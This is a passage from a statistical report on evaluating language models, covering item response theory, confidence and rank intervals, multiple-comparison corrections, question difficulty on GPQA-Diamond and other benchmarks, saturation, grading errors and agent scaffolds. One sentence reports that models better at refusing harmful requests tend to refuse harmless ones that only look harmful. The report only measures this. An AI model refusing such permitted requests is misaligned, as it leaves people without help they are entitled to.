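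Such effects occur in real benchmarks. Luo, Jiang and colleagues analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers overall, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction. Two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Some apparent differences in skill may therefore be preferences for certain answers.

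Luo and colleagues represented these patterns by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between a model and an item from the model's log-odds of success on that item. They also estimated how much each model gained from favoring particular answers. Two of the models had totals that differed by 14 items. After the researchers removed this gain from the scores, one rose hundreds of places in the ranking and the other fell hundreds of places.

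For AI agents, the scaffold around the model causes a similar problem. Hardy and colleagues studied agent leaderboards using a mixed-effects model with separate effects for each model-task and model-scaffold combination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed model-scaffold pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A company can therefore trust such a ranking when choosing a finished agent, even though it may be a poor guide to which model is better.

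### How many items a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. In the notation used here, Miller's formula for the number of items is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{W_A+W_B}{K}\right)$$

where δ is the gap to detect and ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the models' chances of success. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. In the example, ω² is 0.018 and the other term in brackets is 0.0255. To detect a gap of two points, the evaluator needs

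$$n=\frac{7.85\times0.0437}{0.02^2}\approx 860$$

An evaluator would need 860 items with ten trials each, or about 5,400 items with one trial each. With ten trials per item but ignoring the pairing, the evaluator would need about 2,900 items.

The 200-item benchmark has only a 27% chance of detecting a real two-point gap, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two models are equal. A significant result would overstate the real gap by at least 0.9 points, because only an observed gap of 2.9 points or more would be significant.

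### Many models, many comparisons

The 22 models in NIST's report make 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 12 false differences on average. These would tend to come in groups, because a model that scores high by chance can appear to beat several others.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 231 pairs, the level for each test falls from 0.05 to about 0.0002, and the gap needed for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.70 standard errors. This keeps the chance of even one false difference among the 231 pairs at or below 5%. In the 200-item example, a gap would have to reach 5.5 points, so the 4-point gap would no longer be significant. Detecting a two-point gap with 80% power would take about 2,250 items instead of 860.

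Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/231, the second with 0.05/230 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false differences but limits their expected share of all reported differences to 5%. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/231, and reports those k differences as significant. The 4-point gap has a p-value of about 0.007, so it would pass if at least 31 other pairs had smaller p-values. That is likely on a leaderboard with both strong and weak models. This method suits a survey of differences, but an evaluator who wants to claim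 that one particular model beats all its rivals needs Bonferroni or Holm.

Evaluators also have to decide how many comparisons to correct for. On a 22-model leaderboard, correcting for all 231 pairs is safer than correcting for only the 21 pairs of neighbors, even for someone interested only in neighbors, because the results determine which models are neighbors.

### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can also show a range of possible ranks for each model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a way to build this range from pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. For example, if 3 of 22 models are significantly better and 12 are significantly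 worse, the model's range is 4th to 10th place.

The evaluator can aim for 95% coverage for one chosen model or for all models at once. Covering all of them requires wider intervals. *csranks* (2024), a package for the statistical language R, computes both kinds of interval and a set of candidates for the top places.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. For this fixed set of questions and wordings, every model had a single possible rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. This is NIST's distinction between the two accuracies, applied to ranks. Treating the wordings as a sample made little difference.

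With so much data, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as two points. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) extends the approach to predict a model's rank on a new subject. In its demonstration with 47 subjects, every model except Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed rank from subject to subject.

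### How often published rankings survive

Tests of published rankings from 2026 suggest that neighboring places are often uncertain, while larger differences usually hold. Zhou and colleagues ran 99 LeetCode problems five times each and still could not tell apart 12 of 15 neighboring pairs in generalized accuracy, including those among the top three. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well models and people predicted the success of 30 business ventures. Only 96 of 253 pairs differed significantly, even at a lenient 10% level.

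Even a large benchmark may not show which of two models with similar scores is better. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024. MMLU has 14,042 questions, but 3 of the 8 gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only the total scores and could not compare the models' answers question by question, so a paired analysis might well confirm some of these differences.

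*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses item-level results and a stricter standard. It counts a pair of models as resolved only if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, which requires a gap of at least 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 items, 4 of the 9 pairs of neighboring models did not meet this standard.

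The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. One of the additional pairs had a gap of 6.6 points. Detecting that gap would take 432 items if the items were independent, but 13,621 under the clustered calculation, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. The clustered figure applies to claims about subjects beyond these 14.

Some leaderboards separate models much more clearly. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of 36 paired differences remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Both exceptions were between models adjacent in the ranking. In *TraceDance*, nine models formed three groups, with Claude Opus 4.8 alone at the top and no significant differences between adjacent models within the other two groups. Whether the differences in a ranking are significant depends on the number of items, how far apart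 the models are, and how similarly they behave.

Another problem is that the model with the highest score is likely to have had some luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from a benchmark, ranking the models again and measuring how far each winner's score on those tasks exceeded its original score. Adjusting for the effect lowered the score of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified (173 models, 500 tasks) from 79.2% to 78.3%. To check the method, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured them again on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

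They placed 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified and found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks. These groups may be somewhat too large, because the grouping depends on whether rank intervals share a place, and each draw contained only about 268 of the 500 tasks, which makes the ranks less stable than those from the full benchmark. The adjustment to the winning score, however, corrects for the smaller draws. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points due to luck.

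## What the tests of 22 models showed

Keller and colleagues applied their methods to simulated data and to answers from 22 frontier models, the most capable systems available at the time. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On its summary page, NIST uses GPQA-Diamond to compare intervals and item difficulties, and the other two benchmarks to show how the sources of variation differ between tasks and between languages.

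### How people made the three benchmarks

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions that people should not be able to answer by searching the web. An expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Three experts in other fields then tried it with full use of the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts in other fields scored 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Experts in the same field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized afterwards.

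*USA* (2026) describes three nested sets of GPQA questions, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. Diamond is the smallest. A question qualified for Diamond if most outsiders failed it and both experts got it right, or if one expert got it right and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which is below 100% because the second route admitted questions that one expert got wrong.

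BIG-Bench Hard is a selection from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Its makers dropped several kinds of tasks, including those with fewer than 103 examples, those without human scores for comparison, and those on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists these rules, which left 23 tasks. Some researchers count 27 because two of the tasks come in three sizes each. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions in total.

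The tasks are no longer hard for leading models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported scores above 90% and introduced a harder replacement. It also noted that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and that some questions have shortcuts. For example, in a task about recognizing shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle.

Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) translated MMLU's English questions, which cover 57 school and professional subjects, into 41 other languages. They combined machine translation, corrections by native speakers and existing professional translations. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked.

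Singh and colleagues also had annotators examine 2,850 of the English questions. The annotators judged, by majority vote, that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The Lite version contains only languages with human translations or human corrections. Its original release had 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally neutral questions in each of 15 languages, including English, or 6,000 in total.

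### Intervals on GPQA-Diamond

The methods gave similar accuracy estimates for each model but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest, with the regression-free method in between. NIST shows these results for a selection of the models in a chart, with no table of numbers, so readers can see which intervals are narrower but cannot calculate exactly by how much. For scale, the earlier 200-item example, which is almost the same size as GPQA-Diamond, gave ±6.0 points for generalized accuracy with one trial per item.

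In a caption, NIST attributes the difference between the simple average and the regression-free method to the number of trials per item, so that part of the improvement comes from collecting more answers rather than from a better formula. The GLMM's contribution is to narrow the intervals further than the regression-free method does.

Real benchmark results cannot show whether the narrower intervals are right, because nobody knows a model's true generalized accuracy on graduate-level science. Keller and colleagues needed simulations, where the true value is known, to check this. The GLMM's good results in simulation apply to GPQA-Diamond only to the extent that the simulated data resemble the real answers.

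### Which questions were hard

NIST used the GLMM to estimate the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions and found that the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics or biology questions.

This affects how to read an overall score, because Diamond has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology. Suppose a model scores 70% in chemistry and 90% in the other two subjects. Its overall score is 80.6%, but would be 83.3% if the three subjects counted equally. Two models with the same total could also have quite different strengths, so the chemistry score is more useful to a chemical company.

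*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found a similar weakness in chemistry among reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. It suggests this is because many of the physics problems can be split into several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialist knowledge or field-specific steps, such as breaking down a reaction. But the models in that study also lagged in biology, whereas in NIST's tests biology was easier than chemistry.

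The small number of biology questions may account for some of the disagreement. If question scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average over 19 questions has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for physics or chemistry. Testing more models does not reduce this error, because they all answer the same 19 questions. The chemistry result is more reliable, although it applies to chemistry questions that passed GPQA's filter, not to chemistry in general.

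### Why the writers' labels predicted so little

GPQA's writers labeled their questions by difficulty, and NIST compared three of the labels, "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert", with the GLMM's estimates of difficulty. The typical question was about equally hard for the models under all three labels. The labels differed mainly in how much difficulty varied from question to question, which was most for the undergraduate questions and least for the expert ones. An evaluator who used the labels to build an easy test and a hard one could therefore end up with two tests of similar difficulty for these models.

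NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the writers' difficulty labels may be inaccurate even for people.

Other benchmarks provide good evidence that people and models find different questions difficult. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems but −0.08 on another. On ARC, a set of school science questions, even experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard correlated only weakly with difficulty for models.

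To check that their difficulty estimates were not just noise, Kordi and colleagues also tested newer models that had played no part in the estimation. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. A question's difficulty for language models thus seems to carry over to new models, even though human measures of difficulty capture little of it.

Their results also lend some support to NIST's other explanation, because the human measures of difficulty did not agree consistently. A question writer's difficulty label is a prediction by someone who already knows the answer. It also describes a level of education rather than the chance of a mistake. More people may get a long undergraduate calculation wrong than a specialist question about a fact that every specialist knows.

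A researcher could test the labels fairly easily with GPQA. Two experts rated each question on a four-point scale, according to *Beyond the Singular* (2025), so the researcher could check whether their ratings match the writers' labels. The researcher could also check whether experts failed "expert" questions more often than undergraduate ones. The full set of 546 questions would be better for this than Diamond, which excludes most of the questions that experts got wrong.

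That exclusion may have weakened the relationship. Diamond keeps only questions that experts can answer and most outsiders cannot, so its questions probably vary less in difficulty for people than the original set did. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation, so the relationship might be stronger in the full set. Differences between subjects could also hide a relationship, for instance if chemists reserved "expert" for harder questions than physicists did. Fitting a GLMM with effects for both subject and label could test for this.

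A real difference between people and models is the more likely main cause on current evidence, because it appears in several datasets with different kinds of labels. But NIST's comparison alone cannot separate it from poor labeling or the effects of the filter.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

NIST says difficulty estimates can help find questions that may be flawed. If all 22 models fail a question, it may be very hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A specialist can review the 10 or 20 hardest questions much faster than all 198.

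GPQA-Diamond probably contains some faulty questions. The experts' adjusted score of 74% suggests that up to about a quarter of the original questions could be faulty. Diamond's filter should have removed most of those, but an expert can agree with a listed answer for the wrong reason. A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question, either by luck or by inferring what the writer intended.

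Difficulty alone is a crude sign that a question's answer key is wrong. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones on an ordinary hard question, but less often when the key is wrong, because they tend to agree on the answer that is actually right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this difference to detect wrong keys. For each question, they fitted one curve assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the key, and another assuming that it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

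They used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions that the test ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys, not counting questions that were only ambiguous. When the questions were ranked by how often all the models disagreed with the key, which is close to ranking them by difficulty, 73.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys. For both figures, GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong after seeing the judgments of several other strong models. A related study, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), looked for unusual patterns in the answers to nine benchmarks. Experts found problems in up to 84% of the questions it flagged.

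Land and Bikel counted all of GPQA-Diamond's keys as correct when they measured the test's accuracy, because its questions are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. The wrong keys behind the 95% are therefore all in the other six benchmarks, so the figure does not show how well the test would work on GPQA-Diamond.

A GLMM with one ability per model and one difficulty per question cannot represent a question on which better models do worse. It estimates such a question to be very hard. An evaluator looking for wrong answer keys should therefore sort questions by difficulty and also plot each suspicious question's results against the models' abilities.

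Reviewing only the questions that models fail also introduces a bias. It removes errors that lower scores but leaves faulty questions on which the models' answers match the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own search for errors and treats its counts as minimums. Even so, on some benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, it found that the share of faulty questions was larger than the reported error rates of leading models. On such benchmarks, faulty questions could account for most of the answers still marked wrong. Checking a random sample of the questions that models pass would show how much the review has missed.

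### Two tasks with the same average

NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Penguins in a Table and Formal Fallacies, on which a set of the tested models averaged about 83%. On Formal Fallacies, the models' answers to the same question changed more often between trials than on Penguins, but their success rates differed less from question to question.

These two contrasts are largely the same fact, because the between-question and within-question variances add up to a fixed total for a given average (0.141 at 83%). If one is larger, the other must be smaller.

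Two extreme, hypothetical tasks show what the split means for a user. In Task A, the model solves the same 83% of the questions every time and never solves the rest. In Task B, it has an 83% chance of solving each question. Each question has two possible answers.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Between-question variance | 0.141 | 0 |
| Within-question variance | 0 | 0.141 |
| Chance that two runs of a question disagree | 0% | 28% |
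| Accuracy of a majority vote over five runs | 83% | 96% |
| Questions solved ten times out of ten, on average | 83% | 16% |

Asking the model the same Task A question again doesn't help, because it repeats its mistakes. Getting the same answer each time therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct. The user needs to check answers against another source, such as a calculator or a colleague, or learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and can then rely on it for the rest.

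In Task B, the model has a 17% chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked, but asking twice helps. If the two answers agree, they are right 96% of the time, and if they disagree, the user knows to look more closely. A company that ran the same questions through the model every day would see occasional errors on any of them in Task B. In Task A, it would get the same result for each question every day, whether right or wrong.

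Real tasks fall somewhere between the two. On the LeetCode programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance of a single result for the median model, and for 59% to 95% across models, which is closer to Task A. On its summary page, NIST describes the contrast between the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks without giving a comparable percentage for either.

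Answers vary more on Formal Fallacies, but the question format may produce much of that variation, so the variation alone doesn't show that voting works well there. An answer can only be "valid" or "invalid", so a model that guesses is right half the time. A model that knows the answer to 66% of the questions and guesses on the other 34% scores 83%, and within-question variance makes up 60% of the total. With five options per question, a model with the same score that guesses when it doesn't know the answer would have a within-question share of only 24%.

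A majority vote does not help with pure guesses, because the majority of five coin tosses is no more likely to be right than a single toss. The accuracy of this guessing model would stay at 83% however many times the user asked. Repeated runs would still reveal the guessing, since two runs would disagree on half of the questions the model doesn't know. An evaluator should look at the success rates of individual questions before recommending a vote. On two-option questions, voting raises accuracy where the model is right 70% or 80% of the time, makes no difference at 50%, and lowers accuracy below that.

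### Comparing languages

NIST splits the variance in the same way for each language in Global-MMLU Lite. An average score can show that a model does worse in Swahili than in English, but not why. If the model fails the same Swahili questions every time, it may lack certain words or facts, or the translation may be wrong. If its result on a given question changes from run to run, it probably has a weak grasp of the language and may benefit from several attempts. A developer would respond to consistent failures by checking translations and adding training data, while inconsistent results matter more to a user who sees only one answer.

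Such an analysis is most needed for languages with little text available for training. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models on the larger Global-MMLU. On culturally neutral questions, the standard deviation of a model's scores across languages averaged 3.2 points for languages with plentiful data and 6.4 for those with little. On culturally sensitive questions, the figures were 3.9 and 6.8. The ranking of the models also changed more on the sensitive questions.

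In the Lite version, which has equal numbers of culturally sensitive and other questions, models did worse on the sensitive ones. On the larger benchmark, they did better on the sensitive questions, mainly because many of those come from the humanities and social sciences, where models are strong. The equal numbers in Lite prevent this misleading comparison.

Translating the benchmark does not remove its American and European slant. Of the culturally sensitive questions that Singh and colleagues could assign to one region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Generalized accuracy for Swahili on Global-MMLU Lite is therefore a model's expected score on similar questions in Swahili, many of them from American examinations. A health ministry in Tanzania that wants to know how well a model answers its citizens' questions would need test questions collected there.

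## Where the statistical assumptions can fail

The intervals and difficulty estimates from the tests of 22 models depend on assumptions about the items, the models and the testing conditions. An evaluator can check several of these assumptions by comparing a fitted GLMM's predictions with the answers the models actually gave.

### Assumptions about the items

A GLMM usually assumes that item difficulty is normally distributed. In the earlier example with 120 easy items and 80 hard ones, this assumption made the estimate 1.8 points too high. The standard check is to simulate results from the fitted GLMM and compare them with the real ones. In that example, the fitted curve implies the AI model has a 60% to 90% chance of success on about 85 of the 200 items, but the benchmark has no items in that range.

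A histogram of the GLMM's difficulty estimates is a weaker check, because fitting pulls each estimate toward the assumed normal curve. If the simulated results look wrong, the evaluator can give each subject its own average difficulty, replace the normal curve with a mixture of two normal curves, or use the simple average instead.

Real benchmarks have gaps in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) estimates item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescales each set to run from 0 to 1. The widest stretch with no items covers 16.5% of the scale on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 6.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The paper also proves that if a model improves only within such a gap, no number of repeated trials is guaranteed to reveal the improvement.

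The assumption that items are independent fails when questions share a passage or template, which makes intervals for generalized accuracy too narrow. An evaluator can check for this in a GLMM by subtracting each model's predicted chance of success from its actual result on every item, then correlating these differences for pairs of items. If pairs that share a passage or template correlate more than other pairs, the GLMM needs a random effect for the shared passage or template. Adding this effect does not correct for a biased selection of items.

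The simplest GLMM also gives each model a single ability, which makes sense only if all the items depend on the same strengths. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this isn't true of safety benchmarks. They estimated abilities separately on eight benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single "safety ability" would let strength on one kind of test hide weakness on the other.

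Tests of knowledge and reasoning seem more uniform. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found strong correlations between models' abilities on most of the benchmarks it examined for pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. An evaluator could check GPQA-Diamond by estimating models' chemistry and physics abilities separately and correlating them. With 22 models this is a weak check, because an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.82. If the abilities appear to differ, the evaluator can add an effect for each combination of model and subject, or report the subjects separately.

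### How many models the estimates need

AI benchmarks have many questions and few test-takers, the reverse of a school exam, which may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects IRT. They simulated answers under three common IRT models, using item parameters and distributions of model capability from six widely used language model benchmarks. Because they had set the true values, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered them. Across 18,000 conditions, they tested whether each tool could run at all, how it handled larger data sets, and how reliable its rankings, predicted scores and item estimates were.

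Two of the tools are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood works much like the GLMM fitting described earlier, but averages over abilities instead of easiness. Markov chain Monte Carlo is the sampling method that HiBayES uses. The other two tools scale better. Variational inference replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is quick to fit. The pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou and colleagues used in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, has one neural network for the models and another for the items, and combines their outputs in an IRT formula.

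The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with a very large benchmark may therefore have to use an estimator that needs more models than are available. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites a more specific warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. Bulut also follows their advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values used to generate the data.

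NIST used 22 models, so the warning about item estimates applies to its difficulty estimates for individual questions. The computing problem probably doesn't apply, because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions and Bulut fitted each GLMM to 166 runs of 500 tasks in a few minutes.

The finding about unevenly distributed models also matters less for a textbook GLMM, which assumes a normal distribution for the items but no distribution for the models. With 198 items, the random choice of items makes the estimated spread of difficulty uncertain by only about 5%, even if individual difficulties are poorly known. Generalized accuracy depends on the overall spread, so it is more reliable than a list of the hardest questions. Rankings are also reliable when every model has answered every item, because they match the order of the average scores.

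Bulut's simulations provide more direct evidence. Each simulated leaderboard had 15 models, 6 scaffolds and either 200 or 500 tasks, and covered about 27 or 54 of the 90 possible model-scaffold pairs. The GLMM's estimates of task difficulty had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. But this was close to a best case, because the data were generated from the same equation that the GLMM fitted.

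Sun and colleagues got stable difficulty estimates from only 12 models, which they chose to cover a wide range of capability. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each model in turn, the new estimates for GPQA-Diamond always correlated with the originals at 0.98 or higher. This test is lenient because each repetition kept 11 of the 12 models. NIST's models were also all frontier systems, which probably resemble one another more than Sun and colleagues' models did. If NIST's 22 models came in families of four, and results within a family correlated at 0.5 on each item, they would provide about as much information on an item's difficulty as nine unrelated models.

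Estimating a separate discrimination for each item requires even more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

The evidence is mixed on whether to let discrimination vary between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' tests rejected equal discrimination, but Sun and colleagues found that it did better on 21 of 25 benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Sun and colleagues had only 12 models for most benchmarks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Bulut found that varying discrimination fitted the coding results better, but the ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from equal discrimination.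 For 22 models, equal discrimination is a reasonable simplification, though a good fit would not show that all items separate models equally well.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. In an earlier round of tests by CAISI, the best score on GPQA was 86.9%. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond.

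CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives more exact scores for five models, from 90.4% to 95.5%. These correspond to 9 wrong answers for GPT-5.5 and between 14 and 19 for each of the others. Even if no two models missed the same question, all five would have answered 121 of the 198 questions correctly, and those 121 do not help to rank them.

In the simplest GLMM, one answer to an item carries an amount of information about ability equal to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.038 at 96%, so an evaluator needs about 6.5 times as many answers to measure ability equally well. For 198 equally hard items with one trial each, the standard errors are:

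| Accuracy | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of ability (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 96% | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

A saturated benchmark looks precise on the percentage scale but measures ability poorly. On a 200-question benchmark, a model that improves from 96% to 98% halves its error rate by answering only four more questions correctly. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the gain is 1.2 standard errors, well short of statistical significance.

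The usual formula for uncertainty fails for scores at the very top of the scale. CAISI's July results list GPT-5.5's score on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems, as 100.0 ± 0.0. A Wilson interval for 30 right answers out of 30 would run from 89% to 100%.

Difficulty estimates are also unreliable for items that every model passes, because the answers show that such an item is easy but not how easy. Without an assumed distribution, the item's estimated difficulty goes toward minus infinity, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe. A GLMM gives a finite value only because it assumes a normal distribution, which pulls the estimate toward the average. Suppose that 22 models, each with an ability of 3, all pass an item once, and that easiness has a standard deviation of 1.5. The GLMM then estimates an easiness of 0.94 with a standard error of 1.1, which is not much less than the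 original standard deviation of 1.5. Every other item that all the models passed gets the same estimate.

Each remaining failure also matters more when there are few of them. If 3 of the 9 questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong had faulty answer keys, its accuracy on the other 195 would be about 97%.

Some item-level models can still separate systems near the ceiling. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. An IRT model in which discrimination varies between items gave abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. Jo and Wilson point out that, in such a model, two systems with equal accuracy can have different abilities if they failed items with different discrimination.

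Each of these ability estimates depends on a few failures, so their wide range does not show that the models would rank in the same order on new items. A GLMM with equal discrimination cannot distinguish between models with the same number of right answers. Adding harder items is the more reliable remedy.

### Changing models, settings and graders

Repeated trials measure a model's inconsistency only if the model and its settings stay the same. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, with and without web search. The study ran 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety three times under each of the four conditions, all within a week.

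Without search, the website's answers were less accurate than the API's on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, made the website more accurate than the API. Under some conditions, the three runs disagreed on up to 21% of the questions. An evaluator who changed the search setting halfway through would count the resulting shift as random inconsistency.

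Recording the model version, date and settings makes such a change easier to trace. Repeating a small fixed set of items at the start and end of testing also helps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose a similar check on whether an API still serves the advertised model, by comparing its answers on selected items with that model's earlier answers. Because a model does not always give the same answer to an item, they first measure how often its answers differ.

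Benchmarks also change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompt, a resource budget, a grader and a date. One of Costa's examples is a test from the evaluation group METR that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. For seven systems measured on two versions of the test, a doubling of this length on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (interval 2.0 to 2.6). Combining the two versions' results into one trend would therefore distort the apparent rate of progress.

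Grading errors have the largest relative effect when a model's accuracy is close to 100%. If a grader marks a random 2% of answers wrongly, a model whose true accuracy is 96% would score about 94.2%, and about a third of its recorded failures would be the grader's mistakes. More trials would make the evaluator more confident in the 94.2% figure without correcting it.

Some grading faults are easy to find in item-level data. Bulut compared the totals in the public result files for SWE-bench Verified with the scores reported for the same runs. One run with a reported score of 69.6% had every task marked as unsolved, and another with a reported score of 52.8% had 89.8% marked as unsolved. Bulut dropped both runs. Finding subtler errors requires people to regrade a random sample of answers, including ones marked correct. If a language model does the grading, the evaluator can also test whether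 the model's judgments are stable. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use an IRT model for graded scores to check whether a judge measures consistently when the wording of its prompt changes.

### Agent benchmarks

Agents add sources of variation that ordinary items and trials do not capture. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, an agent's "item" is a whole episode of many steps, and performance depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. Scoring may also require restoring the environment to an earlier state. If one attempt leaves a changed file, the next attempt is no longer an independent trial.

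In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues measured the effect of the scaffold using 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The tasks ranged from web browsing to scientific programming and customer service. The data covered 54 models, counting each reasoning setting separately, and 13 scaffolds, but each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For one benchmark, they calculate the reliability of a model ranking as

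$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n\,n_a}}$$

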